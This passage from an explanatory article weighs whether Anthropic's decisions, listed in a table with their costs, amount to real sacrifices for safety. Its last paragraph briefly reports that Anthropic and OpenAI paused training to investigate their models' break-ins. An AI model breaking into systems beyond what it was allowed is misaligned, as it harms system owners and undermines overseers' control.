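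| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract and other government business | The dispute was largely about civil liberties |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | Good relations with chipmakers | The limits also hurt Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Hundreds of millions of dollars | It makes Claude harder for them to copy |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and flattering headlines | They build trust, and the law now requires some of them |
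| Contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the offer price, if this means 5% of the whole company | It is philanthropy and may do little for safety |

The biological safeguards are the best evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. They constantly put off customers, bring little prestige, and give competitors a selling point. Amodei says Anthropic adopted them because of worrying results in its own trials, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Delaying the Mythos-class models and refusing the Pentagon were also real sacrifices, though the refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to defy a government than of how it handles catastrophic risk.

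The essay and the support for export limits are much weaker evidence. The stock contribution may be the largest financial sacrifice, but a company can give away large sums and still build something dangerous.

Amodei's nine decisions also don't address Calvin's main complaint, that Anthropic is racing to build more capable AI. In most of them Anthropic gave up sales, money or political favor, but none slowed that research. Amodei could have answered Calvin better by citing Nolan's September report that Anthropic took steps to pause training while it investigated its models' break-ins. But OpenAI did the same, so this would not have shown that Anthropic was different.
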